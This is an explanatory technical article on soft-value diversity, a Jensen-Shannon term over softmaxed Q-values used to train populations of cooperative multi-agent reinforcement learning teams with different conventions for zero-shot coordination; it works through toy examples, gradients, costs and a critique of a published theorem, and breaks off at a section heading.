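# Soft-value diversity: training cooperative teams that develop different conventions

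## Why do agents that cooperate well with each other fail with strangers?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to do a task together for a shared reward. Researchers usually train a fixed team of agents until they work well together, then test the same agents with each other. Modern methods often score close to the maximum on this test. But scores can collapse when agents from different teams have to work together, even if both teams learned the same task with the same algorithm.

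The usual explanation is that a task has several good solutions and each team settles on one of them. A common remedy is to train an agent with many teams that have settled on different solutions. Soft-value diversity, a training term that rewards teams for ranking their actions differently, is one way to produce such teams.

### A game with two doors

Suppose two agents each choose the left or right door without seeing the other's choice. Both earn 1 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. A left team, whose members always choose left, and a right team, whose members always choose right, both play this game perfectly. The table gives the score for every pairing, with one agent's team in the rows and its partner's in the columns.

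| | Left team | Right team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left team | 1 | 0 |
| Right team | 0 | 1 |

An agent that trains with the left team always has partners who choose left, so it earns 1 for choosing left and 0 for choosing right. Its best response, the policy that earns the most with a given partner, is to always choose left. With the right team, the same policy earns 0, while tossing a coin would earn 0.5 on average.

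In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used a larger version with ten levers, where two strangers who pick at random match one time in ten. They cut the payoff of one lever from 1 to 0.9. Agents trained only with their own partners still chose levers worth 1, and failed with separately trained agents. The sensible choice for strangers is the 0.9 lever because it is the only one both can single out, whereas neither of the two doors stands out in this way.

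Repeating the game can help. If it runs for ten rounds and the agents see each other's past choices, an agent can start with left and then copy its partner's last choice. This strategy earns 10 with the left team and 9 with the right team. But training with the left team alone doesn't reward it over always choosing left, which also earns 10.

### How a team comes to prefer one door

The standard model for such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Amato (2024) sets out in full in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, every agent receives its own partial observation of the world and picks an action based on its own history of observations and actions. The world then changes, and the team receives a single reward. The agents aim to maximise the expected return, where the return is the sum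 of rewards over time, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

Many methods work through Q-values. Q(h, a) estimates the return from taking action a after history h and following the policy from then on. Q-learning improves the estimate after every step:

Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, h′ is the history one step later, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest Q-value.

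A team's return depends on all its agents' actions together, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with six actions each have 7,776 joint actions. Value decomposition avoids the need for a table with a value for each joint action. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (VDN; Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) approximates the team's Q-value by a sum of one Q-value per agent, each computed from that agent's own history, and trains the sum on the shared reward. Each agent can then take its own highest-valued action, because that also maximises the sum.

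*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaced the sum with a small neural network whose weights cannot be negative. Raising one agent's Q-value can then never lower the team's, so individual and joint choices still agree, but the network can combine Q-values much more flexibly than a sum can. Rashid and colleagues point out that QMIX still cannot exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment.

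The two-door game is such a task. The values of left-left and right-right should add up to 2, and the values of the two mismatches should add up to 0. But VDN gets both totals by adding the same four numbers, each agent's value for left and for right, so the totals must be equal.

A team can still learn to play the game perfectly, because it only needs good value estimates for actions close to the ones it usually takes. Suppose early luck leads both agents to favour left, and from then on they try right only occasionally and almost never at the same time. The sum of their values then has to fit 1 for left-left and 0 for each mismatch. If the two agents have the same values, the solution is 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. This implies a value of −1 for right-right, whose true reward is 1. The team's Q-values are therefore lowest for right-right, even though it is as good a solution as left-left.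 A team that settles on right learns the reverse.

### Self-play, cross-play and conventions

The self-play return of a team is the return it can expect when its own members play together. For the cross-play return, the members come from different teams, and the score is an average over who takes which role. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, give the general definition. For two teams A and B of two agents each it comes to

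cross-play(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

where J is the expected return and the subscripts mark the roles. The left and right teams have self-play returns of 1 and a cross-play return of 0. Teams whose cross-play return lies well below their self-play returns are incompatible.

"Always left" is a convention. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) take the term from the philosopher David Lewis in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. A convention is a regularity that settles a coordination problem on one of several alternatives and then sustains itself. No member of the left team gains by switching alone, although right would have worked just as well. Fukushima and Puphal also warn that a drop in score after a change of partner shows only that some convention existed, not what it was or where in the game it operated. I would be cautious about inferring even that, because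 a stranger can also lead an agent into situations it never saw in training, where its network is unreliable whatever the convention. Cui, Hu and colleagues treat this as a separate problem in *Off-Team Learning*.

Six test environments recur in this research:

- Level-based foraging is a grid world in which agents can collect a piece of food only if the levels of those standing next to it add up to at least the food's own level.
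- Predator-prey puts two predators on a plane with several prey and pays only when both catch the same prey at the same time.
- Cooperative navigation has as many landmarks as agents and pays when every landmark has an agent nearby, so the agents must pick different targets.
- StarCraft micromanagement gives each agent one combat unit in the video game StarCraft II, to fight enemies that the game's built-in AI controls.
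- Overcooked places two cooks in a small kitchen, where they fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it for a reward that both receive.
- Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and build five coloured stacks in order for at most 25 points.

Some of these tasks have the same structure as the two-door game, but with more options and some movement. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a foraging task in which food lies in all four corners of a grid, and two agents that head for different corners collect nothing.

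The starkest results come from Hanabi, where Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by self-play, using four network designs with three random seeds each. (A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, including the network's starting weights.) The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with one of the others. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Twenty members of a board game club also did badly with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15 points, compared with 15.75 with an agent that Hu and colleagues had trained to avoid arbitrary conventions.

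How much worse agents score with strangers than in self-play depends on the training method as well as the game. When Hu and colleagues trained self-play agents to also predict whether their cards were playable, their average score with strangers rose from 2.52 to 17.65, while their self-play score hardly changed. They argue that the extra task pushes agents to act on the literal information in hints and rely less on private codes.

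The same failure occurs in *OvercookedV2* (2025), a redesigned version of the game Overcooked, where self-play agents used signals such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Unfamiliar partners did not understand these signals, and the agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong recipe. On one layout, where partners must agree on how to communicate during the game, self-play agents scored 145 with the partners they trained with and −81 with agents from other training runs.

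### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two research fields study cooperation with strangers, and people often use their names interchangeably. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the older field, ad hoc teamwork, as designing an agent that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. The agent cannot change how its teammates behave, but it can assume that they share its objective. It may well spend part of the interaction working out what kind of teammates it has.

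Zero-shot coordination, in the loose sense, means cooperating with a partner never met in training, without any further learning. Hu and colleagues also gave it a stricter meaning, in which several designers build agents separately, cannot agree on a strategy, and must choose a learning method that produces agents able to work together. The natural test is cross-play, which pairs agents from independent runs of one algorithm. Cui and colleagues reserve the term "zero-shot coordination" for this setting. Mirsky and colleagues count zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents always receive identical rewards.

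The difference affects how to interpret a score. In the ten-round door game, if the copying agent tosses a coin for its first choice, it averages 9.5 with a member of the left or right team, which is excellent ad hoc teamwork. With another copying agent, it averages 5, because if their first choices differ, each copies the other and they swap doors every round without ever matching. Two agents who choose at random until they match, and then stay put, would average about 9.

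### Training with a population of partners

Many methods for preparing an agent for strangers have two stages. Researchers first build a population of competent partners, each with its own habits. They then freeze these partners and train a learning agent to score as highly as possible with all of them. The learning agent doesn't know in advance which partner it will get, so it does better if it recognises the partner's habits and adapts to them. In the repeated door game, this training produces the copying agent if the population contains both teams, but an agent that always chooses left if it contains only left teams, however many there are.

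The best-known early version is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play, differing only in random seed, and kept three checkpoints from each run: the untrained network, the network at half its final reward, and the finished one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) attributes the variety in conventions to the separate runs and the variety in skill to the earlier checkpoints.

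Fictitious Co-Play worked much better when the training partners included earlier, less skilled checkpoints. With a partner that imitated human play, the full method made 10.6 deliveries per episode, compared with 4.7 without those checkpoints. With a partner that acted at random, it made 8.6, compared with 1.0. Fictitious Co-Play also did better than the earlier methods in games with 114 human participants, who preferred it as a partner.

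The seeds may not supply enough conventions. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that independently trained agents are not guaranteed to reach compatible conventions, but nothing in the method makes them reach different ones. If each run of the door game were equally likely to end on either side, 32 runs would almost certainly include both. But if some quirk of the learning algorithm sent 99 runs in 100 to the left, there would be about a 72 per cent chance (0.99³²) that all 32 partners chose left, in which case the learning agent could not learn about the right door.

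Agents trained with different seeds can still learn mostly the same conventions. For example, one published self-play agent for Hanabi, which Hu and colleagues picked partly for its cross-play score, earned 23.99 points with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only by seed. In Overcooked, Strouse and colleagues varied the network design in the population without early checkpoints, and deliveries with the human-like partner rose from 4.7 to 7.0. Seeds alone had therefore left out some useful variety, although varying the design brought no gain once early checkpoints were included again.

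Fictitious Co-Play did poorly on OvercookedV2, scoring between 1 and 46 in cross-play on the six layouts. *OvercookedV2* suggests that its population may have been too small. But this test paired the learning agents with each other, while in training they had met only frozen partners, so some of the failure may resemble that of the two copying agents. Chirra and colleagues later had large language models write policies as program code and refine them by self-play, and these programs achieved the highest cross-play scores on all six layouts. On the layout where self-play agents had scored −81, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 172.

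Chirra and colleagues argue that population methods need a lot of computation and that nobody knows how to build a population that covers the partners an agent is likely to meet. Training more teams from different random seeds adds computation and may do little to improve coverage. Yuan and colleagues instead made teams differ on purpose. When they removed the parts of their method that did this and relied on random initialisation, the learning agent coordinated substantially worse.

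## How does soft-value diversity push teams apart?

Soft-value diversity was one of the parts that Yuan and colleagues removed in that test. In their full method, each team learned by Q-learning to score well with its own members. A softmax turned each team's Q-values into probabilities, and the training objective also increased as these probabilities differed more between teams.

### Where the term comes from

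Adding a diversity bonus to the return predates the softmax version. TrajeDi (trajectory diversity), which Lupu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a population on its return plus a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) weighted by α. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) still builds on this objective. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) applies the idea at each step, where each policy receives its reward plus α times the JSD of the population's action probabilities in the current state.

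These methods train policies that give a probability for every action, whereas Q-values must first be converted into probabilities. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, had already compared probabilities built from Q-values, but for attackers rather than teammates. Each attacker chose when to force one member of a team into its worst action. Its probability of choosing an option was proportional to exp(Q/λ) times a reference probability that kept attacks rare, and a JSD term made the attackers differ. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, by Yuan and colleagues, cites that work for the JSD, which it applies to cooperative teams, using the plain softmax of a team's Q-values in place of its policy.

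Another precedent is Coordination Scheme Probing (CSP), a 2023 method by Ding, Jia and colleagues. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes CSP's first step as training each team "for quality and diversity", before later steps learn to recognise and adapt to teams. Yuan and colleagues say that training a population on return plus JSD alone is in line with both TrajeDi and CSP. Their method, Macop, adds a term that makes new teams incompatible with the learning agent.

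### From Q-values to a divergence

For a population of n teams, the computation has six steps:

1. Sample a set of situations from recorded play.
2. Feed each situation to all n teams' networks, which gives a Q-value Qᵢ(a) for every team i and action a.
3. Turn each team's Q-values into probabilities with the softmax, pᵢ(a) = exp(Qᵢ(a)/T) / Σ exp(Qᵢ(b)/T), where the sum runs over all actions b.
4. Average across the teams to get the population mean, m(a) = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(a).
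5. Measure how far each team is from the mean with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(pᵢ‖m) = Σ pᵢ(a) log[pᵢ(a)/m(a)], and average the n results. This average is the JSD.
6. Average the JSD over the sampled situations, multiply it by α and add it to the return objective.

Yuan and colleagues write the softmax without a temperature, so T = 1. They chose the JSD because it can compare a whole population at once and doesn't depend on the order of the teams. Their theoretical argument starts from a stricter condition, that two teams' action probabilities differ after every possible history. They describe moving from that condition to an average over states and teams as a heuristic.

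The softmax makes the comparison usable for gradient-based training. If the term compared only the teams' top-ranked actions, a small change in a Q-value would usually leave the term unchanged, so training would have no gradient to follow. Adding a constant to all of a team's Q-values also doesn't change the softmax, so two teams don't count as different just because one expects higher returns overall.

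In the two-door game, suppose the left team's Q-values are 1 for left and 0 for right, and the right team's are the reverse. At T = 1, the softmax gives each team a probability of e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.731 for its own door and 0.269 for the other. The population mean is 0.5 for each door. Each team's divergence from the mean is then

0.731 · log(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 · log(0.269/0.5) ≈ 0.111

and the JSD, as the average of two equal numbers, is also 0.111. The unit is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms. A team trained by VDN, with its values of 0.5 and −0.5, would give the same result, because only the gap between the two values matters.

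The maximum JSD for two teams is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which they would reach if each put all its probability on its own door. The JSD also measures how much information one action, drawn from these probabilities, provides about which team is playing. Here, one action provides 16 per cent of the information an observer would need to be certain. The softmax at T = 1 describes teams that are much less decisive than the real ones, which always choose their own door and so could be identified from a single choice.

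### What the teams share

Each team has its own network parameters and learns from its own experience. Members of one team may share a network, as in Macop, where an extra input identifies which agent the network is controlling. When the population trains on return and diversity alone, teams never play with each other, and the only link between them is the population mean m, which changes whenever any team's Q-values change.

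Yuan and colleagues tested this plain version, without the incompatibility term, as a baseline. They trained six teams, each with its own replay buffer, a store of past episodes. The training program repeatedly picked a team at random, added one episode of its play to its buffer, and sampled a batch of stored episodes to learn from. Training lasted a million time steps in total across the six teams.

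Other designs couple the population more tightly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) trains a population for Hanabi in which one "meta-agent" plays all the partners. Its diversity term is a mutual information, like the JSD, and also enters the Q-learning loss with a weight α. Using one network for all partners saves memory and computation, but what the network learns for one partner can also change how it plays the others.

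Even with separate networks, the teams need a common set of states on which to compare their Q-values. In their work on attackers, Yuan and colleagues pooled the states in which any attacker had struck. If teams pool their experience in the same way, each team has to estimate Q-values for states that only other teams reach, and those estimates may be poor.

### The direction of the push

The gradient of the JSD shows how the term changes each Q-value. Take team i and leave the others fixed. A change in pᵢ(a) affects the JSD directly and also through the mean m, but part of the direct effect cancels the effect through the mean, which leaves

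∂JSD/∂pᵢ(a) = (1/n) log[pᵢ(a)/m(a)]

The softmax links the probabilities to the Q-values. Raising Q(a) raises p(a) at the rate p(a)[1 − p(a)]/T and lowers every other p(b) at the rate p(a)p(b)/T. Combining the two results, and writing p for the softmax of team i, gives

∂JSD/∂Q(a) = (1/nT) · p(a) · [log(p(a)/m(a)) − KL(p‖m)]

The logarithm is positive for actions that the team favours more than the population does. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm, weighted by the team's probabilities. The term therefore raises the Q-values of actions that set the team apart by more than this average and lowers the rest. The changes sum to zero across actions, so the term redistributes value among them.

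For the left team in the example, the gradient is ½ · 0.731 · (0.380 − 0.111) ≈ 0.098 for left and −0.098 for right. The right team gets the opposite push. The table shows how temperature affects the result when the gap between the two Q-values is fixed at 1.

| Temperature T | Probability of the team's own door | JSD (nats) | Gradient for that door's Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
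| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.210 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 0.693 | 0.002 |

At high temperatures, the teams look almost the same and the push is weak. At very low temperatures, they already look completely different, so the push can add little more difference. Its strength depends on the temperature relative to the size of the rewards, because multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect on the softmax as dividing T by ten.

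If all teams are identical, p equals m, so both the logarithm and the KL divergence are zero. The term then doesn't push the teams apart, even though the JSD is at its minimum. The teams therefore need different random starting weights to create the first difference. Each team also explores at random, so the teams gain different experience, which adds further differences. When the teams are nearly identical, the push is proportional to the difference between them, so the term amplifies these random differences.

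This also makes it hard to separate teams that have settled on the same convention. Suppose the left door's lead over the right is 1 in one team and 0.9 in another. The term pushes the second team towards the right door, but with a gradient of only about 0.005, a twentieth of the gradient between a left team and a right team. The term is much better at steering an undecided team than at moving one that has already settled.

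In larger populations, two teams with the same Q-values get the same push, because p and m are the same for both. They can move away from the rest of the population together while remaining copies of each other. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found signs of this pattern in Overcooked by measuring the JSD of whole populations and of their most similar pairs. Two other methods that reward diversity, MEP and CoMeDi, raised the population-wide JSD, but in some kitchens their most similar pairs had a lower JSD than those of other methods. The paper suggests that their policies had converged on a few specific conventions.

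Macop's first population in a predator-prey game with three prey shows a similar gap. Yuan and colleagues trained these four teams on return and diversity, before the incompatibility term applied. Three teams learned to catch the first prey and one learned to catch the second, but none learned to catch the third. If the choice of prey were a single action and every team were certain of its choice, this split would have a JSD of 0.56. Moving one of the three duplicate teams to the third prey would have raised it to 1.04. So the objective favoured covering all three prey, but training didn't find that solution.

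### Teams with several agents

In the examples so far, the softmax covered the actions of a single agent. For a team of several agents, the natural extension is a softmax over joint actions. With VDN, this is easy to compute because the team's Q-value is a sum, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp{[Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂)]/T} = exp[Q₁(a₁)/T] · exp[Q₂(a₂)/T]

The joint softmax is therefore the product of the agents' individual softmaxes, as if each agent drew its action independently. For five agents with six actions each, 30 individual Q-values determine the probabilities of all 7,776 joint actions.

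The population mean doesn't factorise in this way, even with VDN. If the left team always chooses left and the right team always chooses right, the mean puts half its probability on left-left, half on right-right and none on the mismatches. Two agents who each independently chose left half the time would mismatch half the time. Computing the JSD exactly therefore still requires a sum over joint actions, although sampling joint actions from each team can give an estimate.

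Comparing each agent only with its counterparts in other teams takes less computation. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) does this by giving agents a bonus for actions that are unusual for their position in the population. However, this method can count one disagreement several times. When the left and right teams each choose their own door with certainty, each of the two positions contributes a JSD of ln 2, for a sum of 2 ln 2, while the JSD over joint actions is ln 2.

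With QMIX, even a single team's joint softmax generally doesn't factorise into a separate distribution for each agent. Suppose a QMIX team values left-left at 1 and every other combination at 0, which its mixing network can represent almost exactly. At T = 1, the joint softmax gives left-left probability 0.475 and each other combination 0.175. Each agent then chooses left with probability 0.650. If the agents chose independently, left-left would have probability 0.650² ≈ 0.423 instead of 0.475. The probabilities of the joint actions therefore depend on the mixing network as well as the agents' own values.

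Applying the softmax to each agent's own values avoids the large sum but creates another problem with QMIX. QMIX feeds these values into a mixing network, so they don't need to be on the same scale as the return. An agent's network could double the gaps between its values while the mixing network halved its weights. The team's estimates and choices would stay the same, but the agent's softmax would be sharper, and the JSD could rise without any change in behaviour. VDN doesn't allow this rescaling, because it adds the individual values directly.

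The joint softmax hardly mattered in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, because they compared only the places in a team that the learning agent would not fill. In at least seven of their eight scenarios, that left a single agent to compare. The problem of scale could still arise in their StarCraft scenarios, where they used QMIX. They used VDN in the other three environments.

### What the push costs

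A policy network only has to say how likely each action is, so a diversity term can change its output without making any estimate less accurate. In soft-value diversity, the same numbers have to predict returns and set the team apart from others. The training loss for such a population takes the form

loss = average squared error of the Q-values − α · JSD

where the error is the gap between a Q-value and its Q-learning target. The first part pulls each Q-value towards the expected return. The second depends only on what other teams' Q-values look like, so it generally pulls the estimates away from the truth.

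When the teams already follow different conventions, the distortion can be small and harmless. Suppose the loss sums the squared errors over both doors, averages them over the left and right teams, and uses T = 1. With α = 0.1, the weight Macop uses, the left team's Q-values settle at about 1.01 for the left door and −0.01 for the right, instead of 1 and 0. With α = 1, they settle at about 1.11 and −0.11. In both cases the team still chooses left and earns the full reward.

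The distortion is also harmless if two actions are equally good whatever the other agents do. If both are worth exactly 1, one team might value them at 1.1 and 0.9 and another at 0.9 and 1.1. The teams then choose different actions and lose nothing. But near a tie, the diversity term widens a gap of size d with a force proportional to αd/4T², while the error term, which pulls values towards accuracy, closes it with a force proportional to d. Under the same simple loss, a difference between the teams can grow only if α is greater than 4T², which at T = 1 means a weight above 4, forty times the weight in Macop.

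In the two-door game, accurate Q-values reinforce a preference instead, because a door becomes better for a team once its members lean towards it. A small diversity weight may therefore be enough to tip an undecided team towards the right-hand door, and the reward then keeps it there. Agents also rarely try the action they value less, so they correct its Q-value less often than this calculation assumes, and the diversity term can move it more easily.

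The diversity term can lower the average return when one convention is better than the other. Suppose two right choices give a return of 0.8 and two left choices give 1. A population of two left teams has an average return of 1 and a JSD of 0. A left team and a right team average 0.9, with a JSD of about 0.092 at T = 1. The mixed population has the higher total only if α is above about 1.1. With α = 0.1, the right door would have to give at least about 0.98 for the mixed population to have the higher total.

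A small weight on the diversity term favours variety only among conventions that are almost equally good. This keeps the teams competent, but it may leave out a slightly worse convention that a stranger might well follow. A larger weight makes such conventions worth learning, but it can also reward a team for choosing an action that is worse whatever the partner does. If such an action is worth 0.1 less than the best one and the diversity term reverses their order, the team loses 0.1 each time it faces that choice.

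In longer tasks, errors can also spread from later steps to earlier ones. Q-learning builds the target for one step from the highest Q-value at the next, and the diversity term tends to raise the value of a team's distinctive favourite action. Without discounting, raising the chosen action's value by 0.01 at each of 50 steps could make the estimate for the first step 0.5 too high. Inflating all the first-step options equally would do little harm, but the inflation can depend on how unusual the later choices are. The team may then prefer a worse route because it leads to situations where the team differs more from others.

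Researchers choose the diversity weight by experiment. Yuan and colleagues found that a weight of 0.1 worked best in the foraging game with food in four corners. They report that a smaller weight can fail to produce diverse teams efficiently, while too large a weight makes teams learn their task less well. Macop also limits this loss of skill through selection. In most of its environments, each new generation starts with four existing teams and four newly trained ones, and Macop first removes the two with the lowest self-play returns.

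## When do different values mean different conventions?

The diversity term rewards teams for having different softmaxed Q-values, but a learning agent needs partners who require different responses. In the two-door game, teams with different values also require different responses, but in other cases teams can differ in one of these ways and not the other.

### Shifted and stretched values

Suppose one team values left and right at 1 and 0, and another values them at 5 and 4. Adding 4 to both values doesn't change their softmax, so the JSD is zero. This is the right result, since both teams choose left.

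Now suppose the second team's values are 10 and 0. Both teams still choose left, but the second team's softmax gives that door a probability of over 99.99 per cent. At T = 1, the JSD is 0.103 nats, nearly as much as the 0.111 between the left and right teams. A difference in skill could cause this, for example if a fully trained team expects 10 from going left and a half-trained team expects 1.

The table compares this harmless difference with the real disagreement at several temperatures.

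| Temperature T | JSD for opposite doors, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | JSD for the same door, (1, 0) and (10, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.103 |
| 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | under 0.001 |

At T = 10, the two teams that agree score about 18 times higher than the two that disagree. At T = 0.1, the JSD depends almost entirely on which door each team prefers, but the gradient for the left and right teams is nearly zero. T = 0.5 works reasonably well here because it is somewhat smaller than the gap of 1 between the doors.

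A fixed temperature of 1 can be far too high for longer tasks. Suppose two agents must walk to the same corner for a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If a step in the wrong direction delays the reward by two steps, it reduces the return by only about 0.02. Two teams that head for opposite corners from the same starting point disagree as completely as the left and right teams do, but their JSD at that point would be only about 0.00005, some 2,000 times smaller.

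### Gestures and decisive moments

Suppose the agents can wave before they choose a door, and waving has no effect on the reward or on anyone's choice. One team that chooses left always waves, and another never does. Agents from the two teams behave differently but earn the full reward when paired, and a learning agent can always choose left with either team.

Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call the differences between two teammates superficial if the same best response is optimal with both. In their example, a learning agent and its teammate must both reach the same landmark, either A or B. If all the training teammates walk to A, even by very different routes, the agent learns only to go to A and fails with a teammate who goes to B.

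Rahman and colleagues also found this in an experiment on a 5 × 5 grid, where two agents earn a reward by meeting in any of the four corners. In one population from a comparison method, several teammates headed for the same corner and none headed for the upper-left or bottom-right corner. An agent trained with them would get no practice meeting a teammate in either of those two corners.

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul argue in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* that changing which states and actions occur, without information about the task's goal, may produce only variations of one solution. This objection applies less to Q-values, because they estimate the reward. In the waving example, accurate Q-values are 1 for waving and for not waving in both teams, so the JSD is zero. A JSD of the teams' actual actions would be ln 2, the maximum for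 two teams.

But learned values are not exact. If one team valued waving at 1.5 and not waving at 0.5, and the other team had the reverse, the JSD would be 0.111, the same as for a real disagreement about doors. The diversity term can create such a gap from a tie only if its weight exceeds 4T². At T = 1, this threshold is 4, far above Macop's weight of 0.1. At T = 0.1, it falls to 0.04, so the same weight could make the teams value waving differently even though the gesture is meaningless. A low temperature best identifies real preferences, but it also makes superficial ones easier to create.

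Whether a gesture is superficial depends on how partners react to it. Suppose members of the waving team choose left only if their partner waves, and otherwise choose right. The team now loses its reward if a member doesn't wave, so accurate values for waving and not waving differ. This team is also incompatible with the left team that never waves, although both always choose left with their own partners.

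The number of situations in which teams differ is a poor guide to their compatibility. For example, a 50-step game could offer 49 chances to wave, followed by a choice of door. The table shows two pairs of teams in this game, assuming that each difference contributes a JSD of 0.111.

| Pair of teams | Average JSD over 50 steps | Cross-play return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wave differently 49 times, choose the same door | 0.109 | 1 |
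| Wave alike 49 times, choose different doors | 0.002 | 0 |

The average is about 49 times higher for the pair that cooperates perfectly. A difference at a single step can also be trivial. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) warns that a diversity objective may lead a walking agent to change one time step of an episode instead of learning a different way to walk.

### Situations that only one team reaches

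Once teams head for different corners, they no longer encounter the same situations. A JSD computed on their pooled experience compares them partly in corners that one team never visits, where that team's Q-values depend on how its network happens to generalise from the places it does visit.

The diversity term can also change these values almost freely, because the team observes no returns there that would correct them. The threshold of 4T² does not apply, so even a small weight can create a large difference. The change is still limited, because the same network must also produce good values in familiar situations.

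Such a difference may have no effect while each team plays with its own members. In cross-play, it can cause failures even if no convention is involved, because a partner from another team may lead the team into unfamiliar situations.

The same problem affects measurements after training. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* pools the agents' self-play trajectories and compares all the agents' action probabilities in those states. Using only states that every team visits would avoid much of the extrapolation. Those states would still include the starting point, where teams choose different corners, but the value gaps there may be very small, as with the 0.02 gap in the example. This restriction would also leave out conventions that matter only later, such as how to approach a particular corner.

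### Does a large divergence guarantee different play?

Yuan and colleagues give a theoretical argument for using divergence between policies. They take the teammates from two teams, i and j, and let the same partners fill the remaining places. They then compare the probability of each trajectory, which is a complete record of an episode. The partners' choices and the environment's responses contribute the same factors to both probabilities, so dividing one by the other leaves

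ratio = Πₜ πᵢ(aₜ | hₜ) / πⱼ(aₜ | hₜ)

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the teammates' action probabilities, aₜ is their joint action at step t, and hₜ is their history. The dissimilarity d is the largest distance between this ratio and 1 over all trajectories. If d is at most ε, Yuan and colleagues call the teammates ε-similar.

Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which d must exceed ε. It measures the difference between action probabilities by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Total variation ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for teams that never choose the same action. The theorem assumes that any state can follow any other, whatever the agents do, and that every action has a probability of at least δ, where δ is positive. For k joint actions and L steps, it requires the total variation after every possible history to exceed

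½ k(k − 1) δ · min{1 − (1 − ε)^(1/L), (1 + ε)^(1/L) − 1}

This bound is incorrect. The proof finds an action whose probability differs between the teams by at least some amount, and divides that amount by δ to get a minimum change in the ratio. But δ is the smallest probability, so dividing by it gives the largest possible change.

A one-step game is a counterexample to the theorem. One team chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the other with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the theorem's threshold is 0.09. The total variation is 0.1, which is above the threshold, so d should exceed 0.3. But the ratios of the teams' probabilities are 1, 1.25 and 0.8, so d is only 0.25.

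A corrected condition requires the total variation to exceed (1 + ε)^(1/L) − 1 after every history. Then at each step, some action is more than (1 + ε)^(1/L) times as likely in the first team as in the second. Following these actions for L steps gives a trajectory that is more than 1 + ε times as likely in the first team as in the second. For 50 steps and ε = 0.5, a total variation just above 0.008 after every history is enough.

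That requirement is hard for competent teams to meet. Two foraging teams may prefer different corners but agree on collecting food when both agents are standing next to it. If their action probabilities are the same after even one such history, the minimum total variation is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Trajectories can also be very different without meeting the requirement, because one important disagreement can be enough.

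Training maximises the average JSD over sampled situations and the whole population, so it doesn't control the minimum in the theorem. Yuan and colleagues connect the two measures by noting that the JSD of two distributions never exceeds their total variation, but a high average can still include situations where the JSD is zero.

For two teams, a simpler argument gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the total variation distance between their action probabilities after some history is v. Then the ratio of the first team's probability to the second's is at least 1 + v for some action and at most 1 − v for another. If the same ratio for the history itself is at least 1, taking the first of these actions makes it at least 1 + v. Otherwise, taking the second makes it at most 1 − v. Later actions can always be chosen so that the ratio doesn't move back towards 1, so the final ratio differs from 1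 by at least v, and d is at least v.

The average JSD between two teams is a lower bound on d, because at least one sampled situation has a JSD as high as the average, and total variation there is at least as high as the JSD. Requiring a difference after every history gives a stronger result, because small differences can multiply over an episode.

This guarantee applies only to teams that sample their actions from the softmax, but the trained teams usually take their highest-valued action. The teams with values (1, 0) and (10, 0) have different softmax probabilities, but they always choose the same door when they take their highest-valued action. Teams with dissimilar trajectories can also be compatible. If two left teams wave with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, d is about 1.7, but they still earn the full reward together.

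### How an average can hide identical teams

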